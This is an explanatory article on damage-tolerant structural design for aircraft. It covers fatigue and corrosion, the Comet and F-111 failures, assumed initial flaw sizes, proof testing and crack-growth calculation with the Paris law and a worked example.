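# Damage-tolerant design and inspection intervals for fatigue and corrosion failures

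## How structures fail slowly, and three ways to design for it

Damage tolerance is a structure's ability to carry its required load with a defect present until an inspection finds the defect. Engineers using this approach assume that a part leaves the factory with a small crack. They calculate how fast the crack will grow in service and use the result to decide how often to inspect the part. The US Air Force adopted the method in the early 1970s, and civil aviation rules followed in 1978. Fatigue and corrosion, the slow processes it addresses, also damage bridges and buildings.

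### Why a structure can pass its strength test and break years later

In a strength test, engineers load a structure beyond what it should ever meet in service, and it passes if nothing breaks. Passing shows that the structure can survive one very large load, but is little evidence that it can survive a million small ones.

Nobody can pull a straightened paper clip apart with their fingers, but anyone can snap it by bending it back and forth at the same spot. This is fatigue, the start and growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part. The clip is a crude example because every bend permanently deforms the wire, while most of the loads that matter in aircraft are gentler. *The Need for Aerospace Structural Health Monitoring* (Pollock, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2021) describes a fatigue load as one well below the yield strength, the stress at which metal starts to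 deform permanently. After such a load, the part springs back to its original shape and looks the same as before.

Cracks start where stress is highest, usually at a stress concentration, a place such as a hole, notch or sharp corner where the part's shape raises the local stress above the average. Rivet holes are one example, and an airliner has hundreds of thousands of them. Engineers express the increase in stress as a factor, *k*<sub>t</sub>, which is about 3 for a small round hole in a wide plate under tension. If the average stress in that plate is a quarter of its strength, the stress beside the hole is three quarters of its strength.

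Whether a crack breaks the part depends on fracture toughness, the material's resistance to a crack running through it. Toughness is separate from strength, and a design can have plenty of one and too little of the other. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) gives the example of the KC-135, an Air Force tanker closely related to the Boeing 707 airliner. Boeing built its lower wing skins from a less tough aluminium alloy than the 707's and designed them for stresses about 50% higher. In roughly thirty cases, a crack in those skins suddenly ran, in aircraft with as few as 1,800 flight hours. The longest crack measured about 1.1 metres.

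Corrosion, the chemical attack of a material by its surroundings, thins the metal, so that the same force produces more stress, and leaves pits in which fatigue cracks can start. Thinning alone can cause failure. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) describes a Boeing 737 lost in 1981 after corrosion had removed over 70% of the skin thickness across a wide area of the lower fuselage.

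Force travels through a structure along routes called load paths. If a part breaks, a second path can take over the load, but a structure with only one path fails.

For about fifty years aircraft designers could ignore most of this. The earliest aircraft were largely wood, which resists fatigue well and is remarkably insensitive to notches, according to *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF* on AFGROW, a website that carries the Air Force's damage tolerance handbook. Lincoln adds that early aircraft rarely flew enough hours to suffer from fatigue, and that ductile metals and cautious calculations protected them further. Many textbooks taught that a design was complete once the structure met its static strength requirements.

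The B-47 losses of 1958 ended that confidence. The Air Force had accepted the bomber on the strength of a static test in 1950. On 13 March 1958, two B-47s broke up in the air in separate accidents, after 2,077 and 2,418 flight hours. Three more were lost by the middle of April, and the Air Force attributed one of those losses to overload and the other two to fatigue. Boeing had designed the aircraft to bomb from high altitude, but from late 1957 crews were practising violent pull-ups at under 1,000 feet, in rougher air. When Boeing finally tested a B-47 under repeated loads, the aircraft failed after 1,275 simulated hours, at a point in the fuselage that the Air Force had not known to be critical.

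### Safe-life, fail-safe and damage tolerance

The Air Force responded in 1958 with a requirement for safe-life design: retiring a part after a fixed number of cycles or hours, before cracks are expected to matter. The calculation starts from laboratory tests of how many cycles a material survives at a given stress. If a part would fail after *N* cycles, each cycle uses up 1/*N* of its life, and after *n* cycles the accumulated damage is

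*D* = *n*/*N*.

When loads vary, engineers add up the fraction of fatigue life used at each load level and expect failure when the total reaches 1. This method, known as Miner's rule, is still in use. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) applies it to count flights to failure.

A test of the whole airframe then checks the calculation. Because no two specimens last equally long, the Air Force divided the test life by a scatter factor, usually four, so a fighter meant to fly 4,000 hours had to survive 16,000 in the laboratory. Four was reasonable for aluminium, which Lincoln says needs a factor of around 3.5, but he puts the factor for high-strength steel as high as 13.

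Safe-life design assumes that the part starts without defects, or with none worse than those in the test specimen. The operator only has to count flights and remove the part on time, which is an advantage where inspection is difficult. Engine makers still set retirement limits for turbine disks this way, as *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* (2022) describes, sometimes with added inspections. Helicopter engineers long relied on safe-life design for rotating parts, although *Real-Time Prediction of Probabilistic Crack Growth with a Helicopter Component Digital Twin* (2021) attributes numerous accidents to process defects, maintenance errors and damage in use, which the method leaves out.

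The Air Force had the same experience. According to Tiffany and colleagues, an F-5 completed 16,000 hours of fatigue testing without failure, but another failed in service at 1,900 hours because of a tool mark in a highly stressed corner of the wing. The KC-135 survived 55,000 test hours, far beyond the age at which its wing skins cracked in service. An Air Force study of 12 fleets in the late 1960s found that more than 56% of fatigue cracks had started at manufacturing or material defects. A scatter factor of ordinary size cannot account for such defects because it covers only the variation among sound parts.

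A long design life does not protect against a defective part. In November 2007, the front of an F-15C fighter separated in flight after a longeron, a beam running along the fuselage, cracked through. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the longeron had a design life of 31,000 hours, longer than the expected life of the aircraft, but was several thousandths of an inch too thin in places. Inspectors found similar cracks in nine other F-15s but no common batch that would explain them.

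Civil manufacturers had meanwhile turned to fail-safe design after two Comet airliners broke up in 1954. In a fail-safe structure, if one element breaks, the rest carries the load until the break is found. Manufacturers achieved this with parallel members, or with straps and frames that stop a running crack. The approach assumes that any single element may fail for unforeseen reasons, and that its neighbours are sound when it does. Tiffany and colleagues regard it as the change that most improved the safety of commercial transport aircraft. The Air Force did not require it for combat aircraft in 1958 because it believed they could not bear the extra weight.

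At first, the operator's role in fail-safe design was rather vague. Somebody had to notice the broken element, and a large break was supposed to be easy to see. In January 1973 an F-4 fighter crashed at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Lincoln concludes from the crash that a structure is fail-safe only if an inspection programme finds the broken member before the second load path fails too. Civil regulators learned much the same lesson from the loss of a Boeing 707 with a broken tailplane in 1977.

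By then the Air Force had its damage tolerance rules, which it wrote after an F-111 lost a wing in 1969. The rules assume that a part has a crack from its first day, in the place where it would do the most harm. Good evidence supports this assumption. In tests under simulated flight loads, according to AFGROW's *Introduction to Damage Concepts and Behavior*, cracks appear fairly early at most holes and corners, and about 95% of the part's life is spent growing them. Treating all of the life as crack growth therefore underestimates it only slightly.

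Damage-tolerant design gives the operator more work than the other two approaches. The operator must inspect named places by a named method on a schedule, and repair any damage found. TU Delft's *Design philosophies* calls this "safety by inspection", in contrast to the "safety by retirement" of safe-life design. It also explains that damage tolerance added inspections to the older approaches without replacing those approaches. If a part cannot be inspected, the manufacturer still certifies it by safe life. The Air Force's version of damage tolerance still includes fail-safe design, and AFGROW's *Summary of Guidelines* lets the designer choose between fail-safe and slow-crack-growth structures. The safety of a fail-safe structure depends on containing a failed element and finding it in time. A slow-crack-growth structure doesn't need a backup, and its safety depends entirely on the crack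 staying small or being found.

### The life of a crack

The method uses four quantities. The starting defect is the crack assumed to exist in the new part. The growth rate is how much the crack lengthens per flight or per load cycle. The detectable size is the smallest crack that a given inspection finds with a stated reliability. The critical size is the crack length at which the structure can no longer carry its required load.

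On a graph of crack length against number of flights, the curve begins at the size of the starting defect and stays almost flat for a long time. It then bends upward and is nearly vertical when the crack reaches its critical size. According to AFGROW's *Damage Growth Concepts*, the growth may take twenty to thirty years, while the final fracture is almost instantaneous. The curve steepens because a longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip, so each load extends it further. The crack does not shrink without a repair. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) notes that steel and aluminium cannot heal themselves, and *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* (2026) calls irreversible growth a largely unchallenged assumption of the field.

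Residual strength, the load a structure can still carry with a given amount of damage, follows the same curve upside down, hardly falling for years and then dropping sharply. A strength test is therefore a poor guide to age, because a structure can pass one with much of its life already gone.

A hypothetical example shows what the curve means for inspection. Suppose a crack starts at 1 mm and doubles in length every 2,000 flights, inspectors can reliably find it at 4 mm, and the part breaks at 32 mm. The crack becomes detectable after 4,000 flights and critical after 10,000, which leaves a window of 6,000 flights to find the crack before the part breaks. If the airline inspects every 8,000 flights, beginning at flight 3,000, the first inspection misses the crack because it is still under 3 mm. The part then breaks at flight 10,000, before the second inspection at flight 11,000. With an interval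 of 6,000 flights or less, at least one inspection must fall inside the window, wherever the schedule starts. In practice, engineers choose a shorter interval than the window because an inspector can miss even a crack of detectable size.

The example also shows that detecting cracks earlier is a better use of effort than raising the critical size. An instrument that finds the crack at 2 mm would lengthen the window by 2,000 flights. To gain as much by raising the critical size, the designer would have to double it from 32 mm to 64 mm, because the crack grows through those last 32 mm as quickly as it grew from 2 mm to 4 mm. For the same reason, according to AFGROW, changing the highest stress an aircraft meets by 10 or 20% would not normally alter its life much, as long as the growth rate stayed the same.

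The way an aircraft is flown usually changes. Harder flying makes cracks grow faster. If the crack in the example doubled every 1,000 flights, the window for finding it would shrink to 3,000 flights, and inspections every 6,000 flights could miss it. Lincoln reports an accident that happened after the Air Force's training command dramatically changed how it flew its T-38 jets without telling the engineers responsible for maintenance, who left the inspection intervals as they were.

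### How much damage fatigue still does

Tiffany and colleagues reproduce a count of 37 aircraft that the US Air Force had lost to structural failure, outside combat, since 1972. Fatigue accounted for 44% of the losses, maintenance for 24%, and errors by pilots or flight control systems for 19%. The share for fatigue may well be too low, because Tiffany and colleagues also say that maintenance damage typically leads to failure through fatigue.

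These figures seem to conflict with Lincoln's claim, quoted in AFGROW's *Overview of MIL-HDBK-1530 ASIP Guidance*, that damage tolerance "virtually eliminated fatigue as a safety issue" in Air Force aircraft. Both can be right if most of the sixteen losses came early. The Air Force needed the 1970s and 1980s, and over a million hours of work, to assess the aircraft it already owned. Tiffany and colleagues say that structural losses fell greatly after the new rules, but their percentages cover the whole period and do not show when the losses occurred.

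Pollock and colleagues made a newer and wider count, collecting 139 fatigue accidents from a worldwide database going back to the 1920s. Of these, 57 were fatal, killing 2,098 people, about 400 of them between 2003 and 2019. Engines and landing gear failed most often, and small aircraft and small operators made up a growing share. The total is modest for a century of flying, though it includes only accidents that investigators traced to fatigue. Pollock and colleagues cite an estimate that fatigue causes 55% of structural failures in aircraft, while *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* puts its share at up to 90% for structures in general. For comparison, the US Air Force's *USAF Aviation Class A Summary* (2026) shows between 5 and 24 aircraft destroyed each year since 2016, from all causes.

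Inspections can miss fatigue damage. SKYbrary's *Damage Tolerance* (2024), an entry in an aviation safety encyclopedia, calls the method "an imperfect solution in practice". It cites a Boeing 777 that lost an engine over Denver in February 2021, when a fan blade broke from fatigue after routine inspections had missed the early signs. Cracks can also form in places that the inspection schedule doesn't cover. In spring 2017, a crew chief found a large crack in a fuselage longeron of a T-38, at a spot where, according to Aerospace Testing International, neither full-scale fatigue tests nor computer models had predicted one. The Air Force grounded all its T-38s and inspected them within four days.

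## The defect assumed at the start: the Comet and the F-111

Every crack-growth calculation starts from an assumed crack size, and the result depends heavily on that size. Small cracks grow much more slowly than large ones, so a designer who assumes too small a crack will overestimate the structure's life. Before the 1970s, designers generally assumed no defect at all and relied on tests of one specimen to estimate how long the other aircraft would last. Two Comet airliners and an F-111 fighter broke up in the air at a small fraction of the life that specimens reached in the laboratory.

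### The Comet's tests and losses

The de Havilland Comet entered service on 2 May 1952 as the first jet airliner. To be economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners, with enough air pressure in the cabin for passengers to breathe. The difference between inside and outside pressure (*P*) was about 8.25 pounds per square inch, 50% higher than in other aircraft. Each flight pressurized and depressurized the cabin once, which made one fatigue cycle.

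De Havilland knew that the Comet went beyond existing experience. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland loaded a 26-foot test section of the front fuselage to twice the working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board, the British regulator, believed that a cabin that survived this pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. British engineers did not realise that pressure cabins might need their own fatigue tests until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers.

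In 1953 de Havilland resumed testing the same section, which had already been through about 30 loadings between *P* and 2*P* and 2,000 at slightly more than *P*. The company applied the working pressure another 16,000 times, until the skin failed from a small defect at the corner of a window. The total of 18,000 cycles looked ample. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's history of the accidents, gives the aircraft's expected life as 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

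On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba while climbing through about 27,000 feet, killing all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services, and a committee of engineers looked for the cause before much of the wreckage had been recovered. They considered fatigue in the wing but thought fire more likely. De Havilland's designers still regarded the 18,000 cycles as proof that the cabin was sound. Comets returned to service on 23 March after modifications to cover what the regulator's chairman called "every possibility that imagination has suggested". On 8 April a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21 people.

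### The water-tank test

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government laboratory, then tested a complete cabin. Its engineers put the Comet G-ALYU, which had made 1,230 pressurised flights, in a tank. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a failure would leave the cabin fit to examine and repair, whereas a failure under air pressure would have been like a 500-pound bomb going off. The engineers also bent the wings to imitate gusts, and raised the pressure to 1⅓*P* about once every 1,000 simulated flights.

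After 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split from the corner of an escape hatch. Algae from the water had stained part of the broken surface, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before it spread suddenly. The cabin's total life was 3,060 flights, less than a third of what de Havilland had expected. P. B. Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, thought this was equivalent to about 2,500 flights in service, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration or landing loads.

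The two lost aircraft had failed much sooner than that. W. Tye, the regulator's chief technical officer, told the inquiry that he found it improbable that both should fail at about a third of the average life, though he could suggest no other cause. Walker was not surprised, because experience suggested that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by at least 9 to 1, and these three varied by little more than 3 to 1. The court accepted that fatigue of the cabin caused the Elba accident. Most of the Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so the court could only infer the same cause there from the similarity of the accidents.

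### Why the manufacturer's test misled

The usual explanation for the long life of de Havilland's test section is its earlier loading to 2*P*. *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) puts the stress from cabin pressure at the edge of a window at about 297 megapascals (MPa). The specification for the skin alloy, reproduced in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962), required it to bear about 310 MPa before stretching permanently by 0.1%. The most heavily loaded metal was therefore close to its limit on every flight. Doubling the pressure would have doubled the stress to nearly 600 MPa if the metal had stayed elastic, but the alloy breaks at about 450 MPa, so the metal must have yielded.

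This local yielding made the test section more resistant to fatigue:

1. At 2*P*, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, while most of the surrounding skin stretched only elastically.
2. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal, leaving it in compression.
3. In later cycles at working pressure, part of the load went into undoing that compression, so the peak tension at the corners was lower.
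4. Cracks therefore started later and grew more slowly than they would have in a new cabin.

The FAA calls the effect cold-working. Manufacturers now sometimes cold-work fastener holes deliberately to get the same benefit. No production Comet had been loaded to 2*P*, so the test section had in effect received a treatment that the aircraft in service lacked.

The overload probably doesn't account for the whole difference. In a later experiment at Farnborough, Atkinson and colleagues applied only pressure cycles to another Comet, G-ALYR. It lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU, which had also undergone wing loads. De Havilland's fatigue test had left out the wing loads too.

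| Cabin | Loading | Cycles at failure | Where the failure began |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Up to 2*P*, then pressure cycles only | 18,000 | Window corner |
| G-ALYR | Service, then pressure cycles only | 6,042 (repaired just before failure) | Rivet hole at a window corner |
| G-ALYU | Service, then pressure and wing loads | 3,060 | Escape-hatch corner |
| G-ALYP (Elba) | Service | 1,290 | Probably a bolt hole near a roof window |
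| G-ALYY (Naples) | Service | 900 | Unknown |

On these figures, leaving out the wing loads roughly doubled the life, and the overload may explain much of the remaining factor of three. This split is very rough, because each figure comes from a single cabin. Tiffany and colleagues also emphasise workmanship. In a metal of low toughness, small manufacturing defects cause wide variations in life, so a test article without a bad defect in a highly stressed place can far outlast an aircraft that has one. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

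In July 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used in strength tests. This prevented overloads in earlier tests from affecting the fatigue results, but it could not ensure that the test cabin was as badly made as the worst one in service.

### The windows and the rivet holes

The Comet's passenger windows were rectangles with rounded corners, although the aircraft's failure is popularly attributed to square windows. The corners had a 3-inch radius, and the opening was about 17 inches by 14. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, lists the claim that a square cabin window failed as a common error. The FAA page still puts much of the blame on "squarish" windows.

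The fracture at Elba began in the roof, beside one of two windows over the aerials of a radio direction finder. The court thought it probably started at a bolt hole near the rear starboard corner of the rear window, where experts found signs of fatigue. But it could not rule out the opposite corner, where workers had accidentally made a crack about 0.2 inches long while building the aircraft. They had drilled small holes at the ends of the crack to stop it from growing, which was normal practice at the time.

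The popular account is partly right, because the openings did raise the stress. Atkinson and colleagues found that the general stress level at the corners was two to three times that elsewhere in the fuselage. But all the cracks in G-ALYR, at sixteen corners, started at rivet holes rather than at the edge of an opening, where the stress was about twice as high as at the outer row of rivets. A sharp-edged hole might multiply the local stress by three, which would more than make up the difference. The rivets helped to attach reinforcement around the windows, so the reinforcement also added weak points.

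G-ALYR also provides good evidence that the Elba aircraft had an unusual defect. After 11,319 pressure cycles, engineers removed the reinforcing plates around its aerial windows and found no fatigue cracks in the skin beneath. The Elba aircraft had failed in the same place after 1,290 flights. The missing wing loads must explain some of this nearly ninefold difference, but probably not all of it.

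The experiment gives little reason to think inspectors could have found the cracks in time. Many cracks were about a quarter of an inch (6 mm) long when the engineers first saw them, and by then about 90% of the life had been used. At one window, a crack was 0.2 inches long, and 794 cycles later it was about to run. Four cracks ran before the engineers could stop the test, even though they had removed the paint and knew where to look. In G-ALYU, under more realistic loads, a crack had grown two to six times as fast. The crack in the Elba aircraft was even harder to find because it grew under a reinforcing plate.

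### Working back to the starting crack

The Comet's alloy went out of use before anyone measured its crack growth by modern methods. Paul Withey, a metallurgist at the University of Birmingham, worked out the missing figures from the old tank tests. He took the growth of each crack from the records of G-ALYU and G-ALYR, and the stress around it from strain gauges. He then fitted a formula for growth per flight, of a kind explained in the next section. He calculated the alloy's fracture toughness from the lengths, between 149 and 180 mm, at which five cracks began to spread rapidly.

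To find the starting defect, Withey used an electron microscope to examine a replica of the fracture surface at the Elba bolt hole. A probable starter crack extended about 1.5 mm from the hole, in the sloping recess for the bolt head, before turning in the direction of greatest stress. He attributes such cracks to de Havilland's practice of punching rivets through the skin instead of drilling the holes first. His formula gives 1,272 flights for a crack to grow from 1.5 mm to its final 165 mm, compared with the 1,290 flights the aircraft had made.

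The match is weaker than it looks because it depends on a stress of 128 MPa, which Withey calculated from the size of the fuselage and the thickness of its skin. The gauges had measured a general stress of 69 MPa. In his formula, crack growth rises with the fifth power of stress, so the measured figure would give about 28,000 flights. He suggests that the frames and stiffeners inside the skin may have lowered the measured stress. A bolt hole raises the stress around it, so a figure above 69 MPa is reasonable, but Withey doesn't show that it should be 128 MPa.

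The calculation is more useful for showing how much the size of the starting crack affects the life. With everything else unchanged, a 1 mm crack gives a life of about 2,300 flights and a 2 mm crack about 830. Starting cracks between roughly 0.8 and 1.9 mm would give the range of lives seen in the three Comets, from 900 to 3,060 flights. The three did not fail at the same place, so this is only an illustration. Still, a difference of about a millimetre between hidden cracks could produce all the variation that troubled Tye.

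### The F-111 and the 0.05-inch crack

On 22 December 1969 an F-111 lost its left wing while pulling up from a practice bombing run at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Both crew members died. The aircraft had flown 105 hours and was pulling 4 g, well below its design limit of 7.33 g. The wing broke at the pivot fitting, the steel joint on which it swings.

Tiffany and colleagues describe a dark crescent on the broken surface, with a narrow, lighter band along it. The crescent was a forging lap, a fold in the surface that closes without bonding as the hot metal is pressed into shape. It was there when the Air Force took delivery, so factory inspection had missed it. The lighter band was fatigue growth from the next 105 hours. The F-111 eventually completed 40,000 hours of fatigue testing in the laboratory, nearly 400 times as long.

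After an inquiry by a special committee of its Scientific Advisory Board, the Air Force abandoned safe-life design and needed a starting defect for its new calculations. Fastener holes alone can have burrs, tears, scores and burns, or be in the wrong place, and nobody could predict and model every type of defect. In the early 1970s, with the agreement of an industry committee, the Air Force chose a 0.05-inch (1.27 mm) crack at the corner of the hole to represent them all. Away from holes, designers assume a surface crack, typically 0.125 inches (3.2 mm) deep. They assume the crack is where it would do the most harm in each critical part, and may use another size only if they can justify it.

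For an ordinary hole, the 0.05-inch crack that the Air Force assumes in a new aircraft is severe. When Boeing took apart the lower wing surface of a KC-135 tanker with 11,500 flight hours, it found at least 698 small fatigue cracks. Most were between 0.01 and 0.02 inches long, less than half the assumed size.

For the Comet, the assumption would have been about right. By Withey's formula, a 0.05-inch crack at the Elba bolt hole becomes critical after about 1,600 flights, more than either lost aircraft completed. But engineers commonly schedule inspection at half the calculated time, for reasons a later section explains, and an inspection at 800 flights would have come before both accidents. Inspectors would still have needed a method that could find a crack under the plate.

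The 0.05-inch rule fits the F-111 less well. Tiffany and colleagues call the lap "relatively large", and an analysis that assumed a much smaller crack would hardly have predicted failure at 105 hours. Some later parts, including the titanium castings of the F-22 fighter, have also needed larger assumed defects. Engine manufacturers generally base the starting size on what their inspections can find. Tiffany and colleagues argue against pressure to relax the rule, citing three and a half decades of success. That record is good evidence for the approach as a whole but weaker evidence for the 0.05-inch figure, because inspections and backup load paths also contributed to it.

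### Equivalent initial flaw size

Engineers can also estimate the starting defect from cracks found later. They take apart a retired or tested airframe, measure the cracks, and use a growth formula to calculate how large each one would have been when the part was new. The result is called the equivalent initial flaw size. The actual flaw may have been a scratch or a burr rather than a crack.

Suppose engineers find a 1.6 mm crack after 10,000 flights. If their formula assumes that cracks double in length every 2,000 flights, the crack has doubled five times and its equivalent initial size is 0.05 mm. If it assumes doubling every 2,500 flights, the equivalent initial size is 0.1 mm. Each initial size gives the correct 1.6 mm when used with the growth rate from which it was calculated. Combining the 0.1 mm initial size with the faster growth rate would predict a 3.2 mm crack, twice the real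 length.

The two published estimates of the Comet's initial defect differ by a factor of about 15. In *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, Withey (1997) used fracture mechanics to estimate a defect of about 0.1 mm in the Elba aircraft, but he later read 1.5 mm from the replica. By his 2019 formula, a 0.1 mm defect would take about 74,000 flights to cause failure. The earlier estimate must therefore rest on different assumptions about stress or growth, which makes it unsuitable for use in the later formula.

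Engineers can use measurements from hundreds of holes to estimate how often a starting flaw exceeds a given size. This works well for ordinary workmanship but poorly for rare defects, because a sample of a few airframes will probably contain nothing like the F-111's forging lap. Assuming a fixed flaw size, such as 0.05 inches, avoids the need to estimate rare defects from such data.

### Proof testing

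A proof test puts an upper limit on the size of the starting defect without anyone having to find it. Engineers load the part beyond anything expected in service. If it survives, it cannot contain a crack large enough to be critical at the test load. They then calculate how long the largest crack that could survive the test would take to become critical at service loads, and repeat the test before then.

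The Air Force adopted this method for the F-111 because it could not rely on inspection to detect the very small flaws that might break the high-strength steel. It tested the aircraft cold because this kind of steel is less tough at low temperatures, so a smaller crack will break it. The first interval between tests was 1,500 flight hours. The Air Force extended it to 3,000 after reassessing how crews flew the aircraft and how fast cracks would grow. A proof test can also slow later crack growth, as the loading to 2*P* did in the Comet's test section. This did not make the F-111 tests misleading, because the aircraft in service were themselves tested.

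The test is useful only if its load is high enough. The critical length of a crack falls roughly with the square of the stress, so a test at 1⅓ times the working load rules out only cracks longer than nine sixteenths of the critical length at the working load. A crack just below that limit can pass the test with nearly all of its life used up. In November 1953, after a repair to the Elba Comet's passenger door, engineers raised the cabin pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, or 1⅓*P*, and the cabin held. On Withey's figures, passing that test could guarantee only one or two more flights. The aircraft broke up two months later, after another 474 flying hours.

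## How fast a crack grows under repeated loading

Once engineers have assumed a starting crack, they need to know how much each flight will lengthen it. They calculate how severely the load stresses the crack tip, then use laboratory measurements to find how fast a crack grows in that metal at that severity.

### The stress intensity factor

In an ideally elastic metal, the calculated stress at the tip of a sharp crack is infinite under any load, so engineers cannot compare cracks by their peak stress. They use the stress intensity factor, *K*:

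*K* = *Y*σ√(π*a*)

Here σ is the stress, in megapascals (MPa), that the part would carry at the crack's location if there were no crack. The crack length *a* is in metres and, for a crack in the middle of a plate, is half the distance from tip to tip. *Y* corrects for geometry. It equals 1 for a central crack in a very wide plate and rises as the crack takes up more of the plate's width. In *The effect of crack length and maximum stress*, Amsterdam, Wiegman and colleagues (2022) apply a formula to their test plates that gives a *Y* of 1.19 when the crack spans half the width.

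*K* has the unit MPa√m, as does fracture toughness, which is the value of *K* at which a crack grows unstably. *K* depends on the square root of crack length, so it doubles when the crack becomes four times as long.

The formula builds on the work of the British engineer A. A. Griffith, who showed around 1920 that the strength of cracked glass depends on σ√*a*. In the 1950s George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who had been studying wartime ships that broke apart, worked out the stresses close to a crack tip in metal. As Paul Paris recounts in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, the pattern of stress is the same for every shape of part and only its intensity differs. A crack in a small laboratory plate should therefore behave like one in a wing if the metal and *K* are the same and the metal yields only in a small zone around the crack tip.

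### The Paris law

Paris had just finished a master's degree when he took a summer job at Boeing in 1955. Boeing wanted to be sure its 707 would not fail as the Comets had. Paris admits that he knew nothing about fracture, and he read about 120 papers in his first weeks. His tests that summer showed that the 707's skin alloy resisted fracture much better than the KC-135's.

A Boeing colleague asked Paris whether Irwin's methods could explain fatigue. Paris thought they could not until 1957, when he saw Irwin's equations for the crack tip and realised that the rise and fall of *K* in each load cycle might control crack growth. By 1959 he had data from three independent sources on two aluminium alloys, and the growth rates in each alloy followed *K*. Three leading journals rejected the paper reporting this.

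There was no shortage of competing formulas. In 1963 Paris and Erdogan, in *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws*, showed that five of them, including Paris's own, contradicted one another and yet could all fit the same small set of tests. They argued that a law should fit many specimens and growth rates of very different magnitudes, and proposed a simple one that did:

d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)<sup>*m*</sup>

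*N* is the number of load cycles, so d*a*/d*N* is the crack growth per cycle. Δ*K* is the difference between the highest and lowest *K* in the cycle, which equals *Y*Δσ√(π*a*) for a stress range Δσ. *C* and *m* are constants for a given material and environment, and a corrosive environment can greatly raise the growth rate. The Paris law is a fit to data, and nobody can calculate its constants from the metal's composition.

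Engineers measure crack growth rates by loading a cracked plate repeatedly and recording the crack length. Amsterdam and colleagues cut a 3 mm notch in plates 160 mm wide, loaded them 13.5 times a second and tracked the crack by its effect on electrical resistance. The slope of crack length against cycles is the growth rate, d*a*/d*N*. On a plot of d*a*/d*N* against Δ*K* with logarithmic scales on both axes, the Paris law is a straight line with slope *m*. For engineering alloys, *m* is typically between 2 and 5. When *m* is 3, doubling Δ*K* makes the crack grow eight times as fast.

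The law covers only the middle of the real curve, which has three regions:

- **Threshold.** Below a certain Δ*K*, a crack does not grow measurably. Just above it, growth rises steeply. Amsterdam and colleagues cite tests on mild steel in which the exponent was 7.5 here, compared with 2.5 in the middle region.
- **Steady growth.** The Paris law applies, at least roughly.
- **Final fast growth.** As the highest *K* in each cycle approaches the toughness, the crack speeds up again and then runs.

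Even the middle region is not quite straight. Amsterdam and colleagues tested 54 plates of 7075, a common aircraft aluminium alloy, and needed six straight segments to fit the whole curve, four of them in the middle region.

Some computer programs use a table of such segments, while others use a longer formula. *Fatigue Life Prediction in SAE-AMS 7475-T7351 Alloy* (2026), a comparison of three crack-growth programs, uses the NASGRO equation:

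d*a*/d*N* = *C*[((1 − *f*)/(1 − *R*))Δ*K*]<sup>*n*</sup> × (1 − Δ*K*<sub>0</sub>/Δ*K*)<sup>*p*</sup> / (1 − *K*<sub>max</sub>/*K*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>*q*</sup>

The exponent *n* corresponds to *m* in the Paris law. The term containing the threshold, Δ*K*<sub>0</sub>, stops growth at the low end of the curve, and the term containing the toughness, *K*<sub>c</sub>, makes growth accelerate without limit at the high end. *p* and *q* set how sharply the curve bends. *R* is the lowest load in the cycle divided by the highest, and *f* accounts for the crack being closed during part of the cycle, as explained below.

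### A worked example

Suppose a part has a starting crack of 1.27 mm, the Air Force's figure of 0.05 inches, and each flight applies one stress cycle with a range of 100 MPa. The other values are illustrative: *C* = 1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> (for growth in metres per cycle and Δ*K* in MPa√m), *m* = 3, *Y* = 1 and a toughness of 30 MPa√m. The part must also withstand a rare, larger load that produces a stress of 150 MPa.

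1. **Critical size.** The crack is critical when the required load brings *K* up to the toughness. Setting 150√(π*a*) equal to 30 gives *a* = (30/150)²/π = 0.0127 m, or about 12.7 mm.
2. **Growth rate.** At 1.27 mm, Δ*K* is 100√(π × 0.00127), or about 6.3 MPa√m. The crack then grows by 10<sup>−10</sup> × 6.3³ metres per flight, which is about 0.025 micrometres.
3. **Growth life.** The rate changes as the crack lengthens, so engineers integrate the Paris law from the starting size, *a*<sub>0</sub>, to the critical size, *a*<sub>c</sub>. For *m* = 3 and *Y* = 1, the number of flights is

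*N* = 2/(*C*Δσ³π<sup>3/2</sup>) × (1/√*a*<sub>0</sub> − 1/√*a*<sub>c</sub>) ≈ 68,900.

| Crack length (mm) | Δ*K* (MPa√m) | Growth per flight (micrometres) | Flights so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 6.3 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 2.54 | 8.9 | 0.071 | 29,500 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.20 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 0.56 | 64,900 |
| 12.7 | 20.0 | 0.80 | 68,900 |

The crack takes about 50,000 flights to reach 5 mm, and about 18,900 remain after that. If inspectors can reliably find a 5 mm crack but nothing smaller, they have only those 18,900 flights in which to find it. A later section derives an inspection interval from this number.

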